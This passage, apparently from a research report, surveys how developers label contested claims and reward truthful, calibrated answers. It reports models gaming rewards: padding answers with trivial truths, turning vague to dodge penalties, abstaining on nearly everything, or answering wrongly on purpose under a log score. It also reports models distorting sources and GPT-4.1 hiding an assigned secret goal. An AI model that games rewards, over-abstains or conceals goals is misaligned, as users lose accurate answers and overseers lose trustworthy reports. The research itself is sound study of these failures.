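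Bengio and colleagues say what the rewriting step should achieve but give no algorithm for it. They also assume that facts will usually explain assertions better than other causes do, and say that this needs testing. They accept that even if there is a moral truth, the system might not find it. Their argument for accuracy covers only claims with a definite truth value. Developers can't use it to decide how a model should answer a question about values.

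Attribution also requires models to report accurately what other people claim. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with FaithConflict, a set of 940 document pairs. Each document presents a claim as the finding of a large study, and the two documents in a pair differ only in that claim. In most categories, one claim fits what models believe and the other contradicts it. The researchers asked 22 versions of language models to summarise the documents, and counted a summary as faithful if it reported the claim as written, with or without a clearly separate disclaimer.

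Every model was less faithful to documents that contradicted its beliefs. The gap ranged from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points and was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some models misreported the source instead of adding a correction. On safety-related topics, one version of the open model Tulu 3 silently reported the opposite of the source in 46.9% of cases.

Models distorted documents on contested topics much less often. On political, historical and moral questions and on open scientific ones, every model summarised at least 86.6% of documents faithfully when asked directly. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that models distort a source only when they hold a confident belief that contradicts it. When the models had to reason step by step first, most still summarised these documents faithfully, but two small versions of Tulu 3 fell to between 77% and 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell to 30.7%, partly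 because it presented documents as fictional or satirical. The researchers had in fact made the documents up, but the task was to report what the documents said.

Attribution is least reliable for settled claims that the public disputes, where a user may well want to know what the other side believes. A rater should separately judge whether the answer reports the source correctly and whether the source is right. An answer that accurately summarises an anti-vaccine article and then says the article is wrong should do well on both.

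### Agreement between usual opponents

Community Notes, the system that adds context to posts on the social network X, avoids having to choose experts. Users propose notes, other users rate how helpful they are, and the system shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree with one another both rate it helpful. Nobody has to state a political view. The system infers people's positions from their past ratings, using a model of roughly this form:

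predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's score + (rater's position × note's position)

A "helpful" rating counts as 1 and a "not helpful" rating as 0. The last term accounts for ratings people give because a note suits their side. The note's score is the support that remains after this adjustment, and the standard threshold for showing a note has been about 0.4.

Suppose 200 raters lean left and 50 lean right. One note is rated "helpful" by 90% of the left and 10% of the right, and a second note by 60% of each. In a simple vote, the first note wins by 74% to 60%, but it would get only 50% if the two groups were the same size. Community Notes would favour the second note, because its support doesn't depend on which way the raters lean.

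This would be a useful way to label answers to questions about values. If supporters and opponents of a higher minimum wage both call an answer fair, that is better evidence of fairness than approval from raters who mostly share one view. The method could also help identify neutral wording.

Agreement between opposing sides is a poor test of truth. Raters judge whether a note is helpful, and both sides can share a mistake. When one side rejects settled evidence, an accurate note may never reach the threshold. X then shows no note, which does limited harm, but a developer who labelled the claim "contested" because the sides didn't agree would be confusing public dispute with divided evidence. Organised groups could also try to pass as members of the other side by rating ordinary notes as that side does, then use their votes on the notes they care about.

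### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version), the company's published description of how its models should behave, separates factual questions from questions of taste and morality. On factual questions, the model should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should generally explain the context and the different views without taking a stance. The exceptions are fundamental human rights violations such as slavery and genocide, which the model should clearly call wrong. This approach comes close to the three rules above, including the need for exceptions.

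Where a topic has several significant perspectives, the model should give each one attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". Those two standards can conflict, since a popular belief can have almost no evidence behind it. The instruction to emphasise scientific support should decide such cases, and OpenAI also warns against "false neutrality" where no valid opposing view exists. The guidance is less helpful when the evidence is divided. Its example answer on raising taxes on the wealthy lists arguments on both sides without indicating how strong the evidence is for any of them. A user would learn that higher taxes might discourage investment, but not whether economists expect the effect to be large.

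According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 revision of the document clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters here because a question like "Why does the minimum wage destroy jobs?" assumes that a contested claim is true.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which the company uses to train its Claude models, takes a similar approach. Under it, Claude should be fair to people across the political spectrum, use neutral terms and generally keep its opinions on divisive political issues to itself. This reticence applies mainly where informed people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people won't like it. The constitution therefore covers all three kinds of dispute, but a labelling team would still have to decide which kind each claim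 belongs to.

### Measuring even-handedness

Both companies have tested their models for political bias. eWeek's *Anthropic* describes a method that uses pairs of opposite requests, such as arguing that the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, strengthens healthcare and arguing that it weakens it. A model is even-handed if it puts the same effort into both. Fortune (2025) reports these scores from November 2025:

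| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 66% |

The differences among the top three are too small to mean much, especially because another language model did the grading. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compared Claude and GPT-5 as graders and found that they seemed to weigh parts of the instructions differently. Claude put more emphasis on whether the two answers had comparable substance and presentation.

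OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1. It looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side selectively
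- refusing to answer without good reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Emotionally charged questions produced more bias than neutral ones, and strongly liberal questions had the largest effect.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because few people ask slanted political questions, so it is weak evidence of how biased the answers to those questions are. ChatGPT no longer offers any of the OpenAI models in these two tests, and newer ones may score quite differently.

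Neither test measures whether answers are true. The five faults in OpenAI's test do not include factual error, and a model could get a perfect score on paired requests by arguing equally well for a true claim and a false one. That is fine when a user asks for a persuasive essay on the Affordable Care Act, but using the paired-request score as a general reward would push models toward false balance on vaccines. Developers should restrict tests of even-handedness to questions about values and questions on which the evidence is divided, and use ordinary accuracy tests for settled claims.

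### Who should set the standard?

An executive order of July 2025 established two principles for the language models that US federal agencies buy. Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gives the White House budget office's guidance on applying them. "Truth-seeking" models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is "incomplete or contradictory". Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

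Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing rules. In May the Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter that applied the memo to its own contracts. Vendors must provide documents about the model and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. An agency can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The rules don't apply to national security systems, and they expire in December 2027 unless the budget office extends them.

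The duty to acknowledge uncertainty fits the minimum-wage claim well. But the memo sets no test for deciding which information is reliable or when it counts as contradictory. Agencies may ask vendors how their models handle ambiguous questions and what any bias tests found, but the memo gives no passing score. An official who considers a scientific finding ideological could use the memo's wording against an accurate answer. The rules seem stricter on one point than OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which allows a business that builds on OpenAI's models to have them argue against affirmative action without the user knowing about the instruction. In a model sold to a federal agency, that would appear to break the neutrality principle.

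Another possible authority is the public. Researchers led by Andrew Hall found that users overwhelmingly perceived some popular models as leaning left, and that a small change in instructions could make many models more neutral and more trusted, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. Hall suggests that companies could measure these perceptions and adjust their models accordingly. This seems reasonable for tone and questions about values, but it would be a mistake for settled claims, because people who reject the evidence will see an accurate answer as biased.

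*Truthful AI*, a 2021 paper by Owain Evans and colleagues, proposed that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this. It also proposed that independent institutions evaluate systems before and after release, but warned that political interests could capture these institutions and use them for censorship or propaganda.

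Their standard suits contested claims better than a true/false label does. If a model flatly asserts one view of how the minimum wage affects employment, an evaluator can object without settling the question. The evaluator only has to show that the assertion has a substantial chance of being wrong and that the model could have found that economists disagree. Somebody still has to decide how much risk of error is acceptable, and the danger of capture is greatest where the evidence is weakest, because there is less to test a biased evaluator's judgment against.

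Dividing the work would therefore be safer. Specialists chosen under a published rule could judge the evidence, and raters with opposing politics could judge whether answers on values are fair. The developer would decide what to reward and publish the decision along with the labels. Governments could require this disclosure without ruling on individual claims. A critic who thought the economists were badly chosen could replace that panel's verdicts and see how many labels changed.

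## Rewarding right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know"

After a panel has carefully labeled the claims, the developer has to turn the labels into rewards. The simplest scheme gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know".

### Why guessing always pays

Suppose a model has a chance *p* of answering a question correctly. Under this scheme, it scores *p* on average if it answers and zero if it says "I don't know", so answering is better whenever *p* is above zero. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than "I don't know".

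Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that this holds whatever the model believes about the possible answers. They compare the model to a student who should never leave a blank because the exam takes no marks off for mistakes. When they asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to reply only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates. They argue that confident falsehoods like these survive training largely because developers tune their models to tests that reward guessing. Only one of ten popular benchmarks they examined gave any credit for "I don't know". Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add that rewarding correctness alone can make a model's stated confidence less reliable.

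### Putting a price on errors

The obvious remedy is to subtract something for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *k*, then an attempt earns on average

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). The table gives that threshold for several penalties, and the average reward for answering at three levels of *p*.

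| Penalty *k* | Answering pays above | *p* = 60% | *p* = 80% | *p* = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

With *k* = 3, one wrong answer cancels three right ones, so a model should abstain at 60% confidence and answer at 80%.

A developer can get the same thresholds without negative numbers by giving errors 0 and abstentions *k*/(1 + *k*). For example, rewards of 1, 0.75 and 0 for right answers, abstentions and errors produce the same behaviour as 1, 0 and −3. A safe half-true answer rewarded with 0.5 also works like an abstention, with a threshold of 50%. A developer who chooses a reward for a middle grade therefore also sets a threshold, probably without meaning to.

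None of this requires graded verdicts. Raters still mark each attempt as right or wrong, and the third value depends only on whether the model made an attempt.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of Kalai and colleagues' paper published in *Nature* in 2026, compares two small OpenAI models on 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but with a penalty of 1 point per error, it scores −56 points per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini scores −5. Both would have scored higher under this penalty by answering nothing. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini always to guess, its accuracy rose to only 21.8%. It would therefore have been right on roughly one in ten of the questions it had skipped, so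 skipping them was clearly sensible.

### Stating the penalty in the question

No single penalty suits every use. A wrong guess about what an acronym stands for does little harm, but a wrong figure for how many people a lift can carry could kill someone. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose writing the penalty into the question. For example, the model would be told to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a mistake loses 3 points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. (Their preprint gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but their formula, *t*/(1 − *t*) for a threshold *t*, gives 3.) With the penalty visible, the same model can guess freely in a quiz and hold back on a medical question, instead of having to settle on one level of caution for everything.

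The *Nature* version tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with the rule stated as a reward for abstaining. All four abstained more as the stated threshold rose. With a 1-point penalty for errors, mentioning the rule in the question raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18. The score rose further, to 0.30, when the model answered twice, compared the two answers, and abstained if they disagreed.

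At penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four models scored below zero without that check, so they were much too confident and would have done better by always abstaining. Telling a model the penalty for an error evidently isn't enough if it misjudges its chances of being right. Training could help if the developer varies the stated penalty from question to question so that the model learns to follow it. The harder problem is that ordinary users almost never say how sure they want the model to be, so somebody still has to choose a default.

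The scheme also doesn't help with some of the claims that most need better labels. Kalai and colleagues concede that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" is a "false trichotomy". If the label for the minimum-wage claim comes from a random economist who took a side in the 2013 poll, it has a 52% chance of being "true". With a penalty of 1, asserting the claim earns 0.04 on average, slightly more than saying "I don't know". With a penalty of 3, "I don't know" is the best answer. A grader with three categories can't reward a description of the split among economists unless someone has listed that description as the right answer.

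### TruthRL

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe the best-known training experiment with three reward values. A right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, so the penalty is 1 and the threshold is 50%. For comparison, they trained the same models with a binary reward of 1 for right answers and −1 for everything else.

Their training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to each question, then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the binary reward gives them all −1, so the model learns nothing from the question. Under the three-valued reward, the abstentions score above average. If the group has one abstention, four right answers and three wrong ones, the average is 0.125 and the abstention falls just below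 it. With one abstention, one right answer and six wrong ones, the average is −0.625 and the abstention is well above it. Abstentions move from above average to below it when about half of the attempted answers are right, as the formula predicts.

Wei and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on questions from one benchmark and tested them on that benchmark and three others. These are the averages, in percent, for Llama when it could also read retrieved documents.

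| Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 | −16.4 |
| Imitating correct answers | 41.1 | 58.9 | 0.0 | −17.8 |
| Binary reward | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 | 4.5 |
| Three-valued reward | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 | 25.6 |

Compared with the binary reward, the three-valued reward cut wrong answers by 28.9 percentage points and raised the last column, which Wei and colleagues call truthfulness, by 21.1 points. It also lowered accuracy by 7.8 points, so the model gave almost four fewer wrong answers for each right answer it lost. On a set of hard questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with the three-valued reward abstained 84.5% of the time, while the model trained with the binary reward was wrong nearly every time.

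The truthfulness score uses the same three values as the reward, so a model trained on the reward has an advantage on the score. Wei and colleagues checked this by recalculating the score on the original benchmark, subtracting half a point for each abstention. The three-valued model still scored 25.2, while the binary one would score about 20.7, based on its published rates.

They also varied the reward for abstaining during training. The next table supplements their results with the threshold that each reward implies and the score if each error lost 3 points instead of 1.

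| Reward for "I don't know" | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Score if errors cost 1 | Score if errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 34.7 | 3.1 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a neutral reward of 0 for abstaining gives the best balance. That holds for their score, which deducts 1 point for an error. If it deducted 3, the more cautious model would be better. The experiment is probably most useful as evidence that adjusting the abstention reward can make a model more or less cautious. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adjusting this reward also directly traded accuracy against false answers on other models and datasets.

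Two further tests concern how the labels are made. In one, Wei and colleagues had the model attempt each training question 256 times. If it never answered correctly, they treated the question as beyond its knowledge and rewarded "I don't know" as the right answer. This raised the truthfulness score from 4.5 to 11.7 with the binary reward but lowered it slightly, from 25.6 to 23.2, with the three-valued reward. They suspect that the list of unknown questions went out of date as the model learned.

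The other test replaced the language model that judged the answers with a simple rule-based checker. The trained model then abstained on nearly everything. It was wrong on only 3.6% of questions, but its score of −3.6 means it got almost none right. Presumably the rules rejected many right answers because of their wording. A model that is right 80% of the time but has 40% of its right answers rejected gets credit for only 48%. With a penalty of 1, it would score higher by abstaining.

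A high penalty for wrong answers magnifies the effect of labeling mistakes. Suppose labels are wrong 7.6% of the time in both directions, the rate implied by Ana and Ben's two-level verdicts. With a penalty of 1, the confidence threshold for answering stays at 50%. With a penalty of 3 it rises from 75% to 79%, and with a penalty of 9 from 90% to 97%. If more than 10% of labels are wrong, a penalty of 9 makes answering score worse on average than saying "I don't know", even when the model is certain. A developer who wants a very cautious model therefore needs very accurate labels first.

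Fixed rewards may also teach too much caution even when the labels are good. *KARL* (2026) reports an "abstention collapse" under a fixed three-valued reward, and finds that groups of attempts containing only wrong answers and abstentions dominate what the model learns about abstaining. In those groups, abstaining always earns the highest reward, even if the model could have found the answer with more practice. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) adjust the abstention reward during training based on the results of the model's several attempts at a question. Their method beat the fixed reward on just over half of the datasets (17 of 31), so the fixed reward remains a reasonable place to start.

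TruthRL improved models of every size that Wei and colleagues tried, but it helped the largest ones less. On the original benchmark, the truthfulness score rose by 32 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and by 11 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Today's leading models might gain even less.

### The case for all-or-nothing rewards

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence against giving partial credit to long answers, such as biographies and explanations. Partial credit seems natural for these because they contain dozens of claims, while a short question has one right answer.

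They trained two Qwen3 models with a reward of 1 if a checker found no contradiction between the whole answer and a set of retrieved web pages, and 0 if it found any. They mainly compared this reward with VeriScore, which, like FActScore, scores an answer by the share of its claims that the evidence supports. The results for the larger model, which has 8 billion parameters, were as follows.

| Measure | Before training | Share of claims supported | All or nothing |
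|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in long answers (%) | 61.9 | 40.6 | 37.5 |
| Wrong short answers (%) | 60.6 | 42.3 | 27.6 |
| AlpacaEval, a test of answer quality | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Average of ten skills tests | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

The all-or-nothing reward reduced errors more and, unlike VeriScore, did not make the answers worse to read. In biographies, the model mostly dropped wrong claims. Its claims per answer fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct ones only fell from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, a set of short questions, the model declined to answer 55.2% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Its accuracy when forced to guess stayed at about 20%, so it had not forgotten anything.

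Partial credit is easy to game. An answer with six true claims out of ten scores 0.6. Adding ten trivial truths raises the score to sixteen out of twenty, or 0.8, without fixing any errors. Under the all-or-nothing rule, both versions score 0. Chen and colleagues found that the VeriScore model learned to game its reward in a similar way, by adding true but irrelevant information and making general statements that were hard to get wrong more often than specific ones. Binary verdicts are also simpler to produce. The checker looks for a contradiction in a single pass instead of splitting the answer into claims, which made the reward two to four times faster to compute.

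The result is strong, but it is weaker evidence about graded verdicts than it might seem, because the two rewards differ in more than their scale. VeriScore requires support for each claim, while the other reward requires only an absence of contradictions. When Chen and colleagues made VeriScore binary with a cut-off of 0.5, answer quality still fell, so judging the answer as a whole seems to matter as much as having two values. They also stopped the VeriScore training after 1,000 steps, half the usual number, because the model's other skills were getting worse.

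In the closest thing to a direct test, the same checker used the same documents but rated each answer from 0 to 10. The model learned to write in styles that the checker favoured. The instructions defined the rating as the checker's confidence that the answer contained no error, so a 5 meant "uncertain" rather than "half true". The experiment therefore shows that a vague confidence rating makes a poor reward, but it did not test a scale whose steps describe different kinds of fault.

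The all-or-nothing reward also has a loophole, because it gives "I don't know" a 1, the same as a right answer. By the formula above, the expected reward for answering is never higher than for saying "I don't know", and it is equal only when the model is certain. A separate penalty for drifting too far from the original model keeps it answering. In a run with a weaker penalty, the model began to give very short, uninformative answers. Chen and colleagues fixed this by strengthening the penalty, and they also stopped training if any skills test dropped by more than 10%. The reward depends on both safeguards, which are easy to add.

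A second drawback is that longer answers are more likely to contain an error and score 0. If each claim is 95% likely to be true, and errors are independent, an answer with 14 claims is free of errors 49% of the time and one with 30 claims only 21%. When every answer in a group has at least one error, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from them, even if one answer has one error and another has ten. Partial credit would give those two answers different scores.

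The checker's instructions also state that leaving out information is not a factual error, so Jim Justice's sentence about credit card debt would earn the full reward. Developers who use all-or-nothing training still need a separate label for misleading answers.

### When a penalty for false claims makes answers vague

Models can avoid errors by learning more, making fewer claims, or making claims too vague to be wrong. An experiment in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, November 2026) gives an especially clear example of vagueness. One model describes a target model's activations, the internal numbers the target computes while reading a text, and another tries to reconstruct the activations from the description. Researchers use these descriptions to look for information a model has but leaves out of its output, so invented details are a serious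 problem.

Bazzani and Mossing first tried penalising false claims throughout training. False claims became rarer, but apparently because the descriptions became vaguer and more hedged. For example, one source text announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary model wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola Chicago. The model trained with the penalty described an "academic event or presentation announcement" involving Korean language or culture, in a "likely university setting". This description is correct but nearly useless for finding out what the model had picked up.

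Suppose a true claim earns 1 point and a false one loses 1 point. "The event is at Cornell", with a 50% chance of being true, earns 0 on average, while "The event is at a university", with a 99% chance, earns 0.98. The vague claim earns more because the reward doesn't depend on how informative a claim is. If the specific claim earned 3 points when true, it would average 1.0, slightly more than the vague one.

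They eventually solved this by training without the factual reward for 500 rounds and adding it for only the last 50. A language model scored each description from 1 to 9 and was instructed to give almost no credit for statements that are true but uninformative. Accuracy improved substantially, while rated vagueness rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. However, the descriptions became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had planted in the activations.

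Chen and colleagues saw much the same drift toward safe generalities in ordinary chatbot answers rewarded with VeriScore, so the problem is not limited to descriptions of activations. Finer grades would not solve it, since both rewards were already graded. A developer who rewards individual claims should track how specific the answers are and be ready to stop training early.

### When the label contradicts the model's belief

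All of these rewards treat the label as the truth, regardless of what the model believes. This is reasonable for truthfulness but can backfire for honesty, as Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) found in *Spilling the Beans*.

They trained GPT-4.1 by imitation on 770 short dialogues, built from 385 school-level questions. In each dialogue, the model gives a right or wrong answer, the user asks whether it was true, and the model admits it if the answer was false. The training carried over to a very different situation, in which the researchers gave the model a secret goal, such as getting a user's email address, told it to keep the goal confidential, and later questioned it. The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret goal. After training, the model confessed so reliably that asking it directly distinguished runs with a secret goal from runs without one almost perfectly (an F1 score of 0.98).

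Li and colleagues then asked whether the admissions had to match the facts or the model's own beliefs. The two are the same on easy questions, so they chose very hard ones that the model got wrong ten times out of ten, giving the same wrong answer at least 70% of the time. They took this as a sign that the model believed the wrong answer. They then made two versions of the training data.

| The model's first answer | Label that follows the facts | Label that follows the belief |
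|---|---|---|
| The correct answer, which it does not believe | "Yes, my response was true" | "No, my response was false" |
| Its usual wrong answer, which it believes | "No, my response was false" | "Yes, my response was true" |

The effect on confessions mostly disappeared when the labels followed the facts, and much of it, though not all, came back when they followed the model's belief. A plausible explanation is that when the model's belief is wrong, a factually correct label trains it to be insincere, because it learns to say something accurate that it takes to be false.

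The study covers one model, whose secret goals came from its instructions and not from its training. The method also made the model less likely to obey its operator over a user when their instructions conflicted, with the rate falling from 72% to 61%. But *TruthRL* reports a related finding. When Wei and colleagues trained Llama to imitate correct answers without any documents to consult, its wrong answers rose from 53.1% to 75.2%. They suggest that copying answers it didn't know taught the model to answer beyond its knowledge.

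To fix this, it is better to sort the questions before training than to teach a chatbot to assert its mistakes. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question every time, the developer can correct the error with documents or further study material. Until the answer changes, the developer can keep that question out of the examples that teach the model to report on itself.

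## Rewarding a stated probability

The reply "I don't know" shows only that a model's confidence fell below some threshold. The model might have no idea, or it might have a 45% hunch. Similarly, an answer given at 51% confidence looks the same as one given at 99%. Developers can preserve these differences by having the model state a probability with every answer and rewarding it for getting that probability right.

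Rewarding a stated probability requires a proper scoring rule, under which reporting the probability one actually believes gives the best expected score. The best-known is probably the Brier score, proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry.

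### Why an honest confidence earns the most

Damani and colleagues built the Brier score into a training method called Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). The model reasons about a question, answers it, writes a short analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Its reward is

correctness − (*q* − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one earns −*q*². If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the expected reward is

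*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The last term is a penalty for misstating the confidence, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*. The model therefore does best by stating its true chance of being right, which gives an expected reward of *p*². Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right if it dates an event to 1912 and a 30% chance if it says 1913. Answering "1912" at 60% confidence earns 0.36 on average, and answering "1913" at 30% earns 0.09. Answering "1912" but claiming 95% confidence earns only 0.24.

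### Why the log score fails here

Another proper scoring rule is the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. A right answer scores ln *q* and a wrong one ln(1 − *q*), and higher is better. On its own, it rewards an honest confidence just as the Brier score does. But if a developer adds it to the reward for correctness, an honest model earns on average

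*p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

The table compares this with RLCR's *p*².

| Chance of being right | RLCR | Correctness plus log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (deliberately wrong) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 65% | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.75 |

With the log score, an honest attempt earns less than zero on average when its chance of success is below about 65%. A knowingly wrong answer stated at 0% confidence earns exactly zero, so the model does better on these questions by answering wrongly on purpose. Both the Brier score and the log score reduce an honest model's average reward when it is unsure. At 50% confidence, the Brier score subtracts 0.25, which is less than the average of 0.5 earned for correctness, while the log score subtracts 0.69, which is more.

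Damani and colleagues tested this with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from a hidden distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer, −1, with a confidence of 0. The model trained with the Brier score predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly. The model trained with the log score answered −1 nearly every time, so it was perfectly calibrated but had an accuracy of zero.

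Removing the reward for correctness is even worse. With the Brier score alone, an honest model whose answer has probability *p* of being correct earns −*p*(1 − *p*) on average, so an answer that is certain to be wrong gets the same reward as one that is certain to be right. When Damani and colleagues trained a question-answering model this way, it learned to give empty or trivial answers at 0% confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

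### How well RLCR works

Their main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 modified questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. The researchers kept both relevant paragraphs for a third of the questions, removed one for another third, and removed both for the rest, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They tested it on HotpotQA questions with both relevant paragraphs included and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

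To measure calibration error, they sorted the answers into ten groups by stated confidence. For each group, they calculated the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. They then averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other datasets, accuracy | Other datasets, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
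| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a second model rating confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Correctness-only training produced the calibration errors one would expect from a model that always claims to be certain, which are 0.37 at 63.0% accuracy and 0.46 at 53.9%. On HotpotQA, RLCR nearly removed the error and lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. On the other datasets, correctness-only training worsened calibration, while RLCR roughly halved the error from before training. An error of 0.21 is still large, about what a model would have if it said "80%" and was right 60% of the time.

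The reward accounts for most of the improvement. Asking the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its HotpotQA error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even when it skipped the analysis, and its answers were then only slightly longer than the ordinary model's. Training the same model to abstain, with half a point for "I don't know", left an error of 0.31, presumably because that reward teaches the model only whether its confidence is above or below one threshold.

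But a low calibration error can be misleading. On CommonsenseQA, where every method got about 90% of the questions right, the correctness-only model looked well calibrated because it always stated a confidence between 85% and 100%. A useful second measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. On HotpotQA, AUROC was 0.50 for the correctness-only model, no better than a coin toss, and 0.69 for RLCR.

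Other researchers have since had more mixed results. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained models on mathematics problems. With Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR cut the calibration error from 0.40 to 0.22 on mathematics and from 0.50 to 0.20 on other subjects, but mathematics accuracy was 2 points lower than with correctness-only training. With a Llama model, the accuracy gap was more than 7 points. Their method, which also has the model state its confidence in its reasoning, recovered much of the lost accuracy.

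In theory, RLCR should not lower accuracy, since the most likely answer always has the highest expected reward. But the proof applies to the best possible model, which training may not produce. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) attributes the loss of accuracy to training updates that improve calibration but partly counteract those that improve accuracy.

A model can also fail to try the full range of confidences during training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that three open models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses before training. Reinforcement learning can reward only the responses a model produces, so it rarely had a chance to reward low confidences. After RLCR training, one model's success rate was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an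 easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their remedy is to train the model by imitation before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question, then set the target confidence for each response halfway between the question's success rate and that response's result. If the model solves a question 20% of the time, its right responses get a target of 60% and its wrong ones 10%. The average target is still 20%, but the model learns to use low numbers and to separate good responses from bad ones. This improved calibration with five reinforcement learning methods and left accuracy about the same.

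### Training the confidence separately

A developer can use the log score safely by keeping it from influencing the answer. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had the model answer first, then treated that answer as fixed and rewarded only the confidence the model added to it, a whole number from 0 to 10. This training can't reward a deliberate mistake because it never adjusts the answer.

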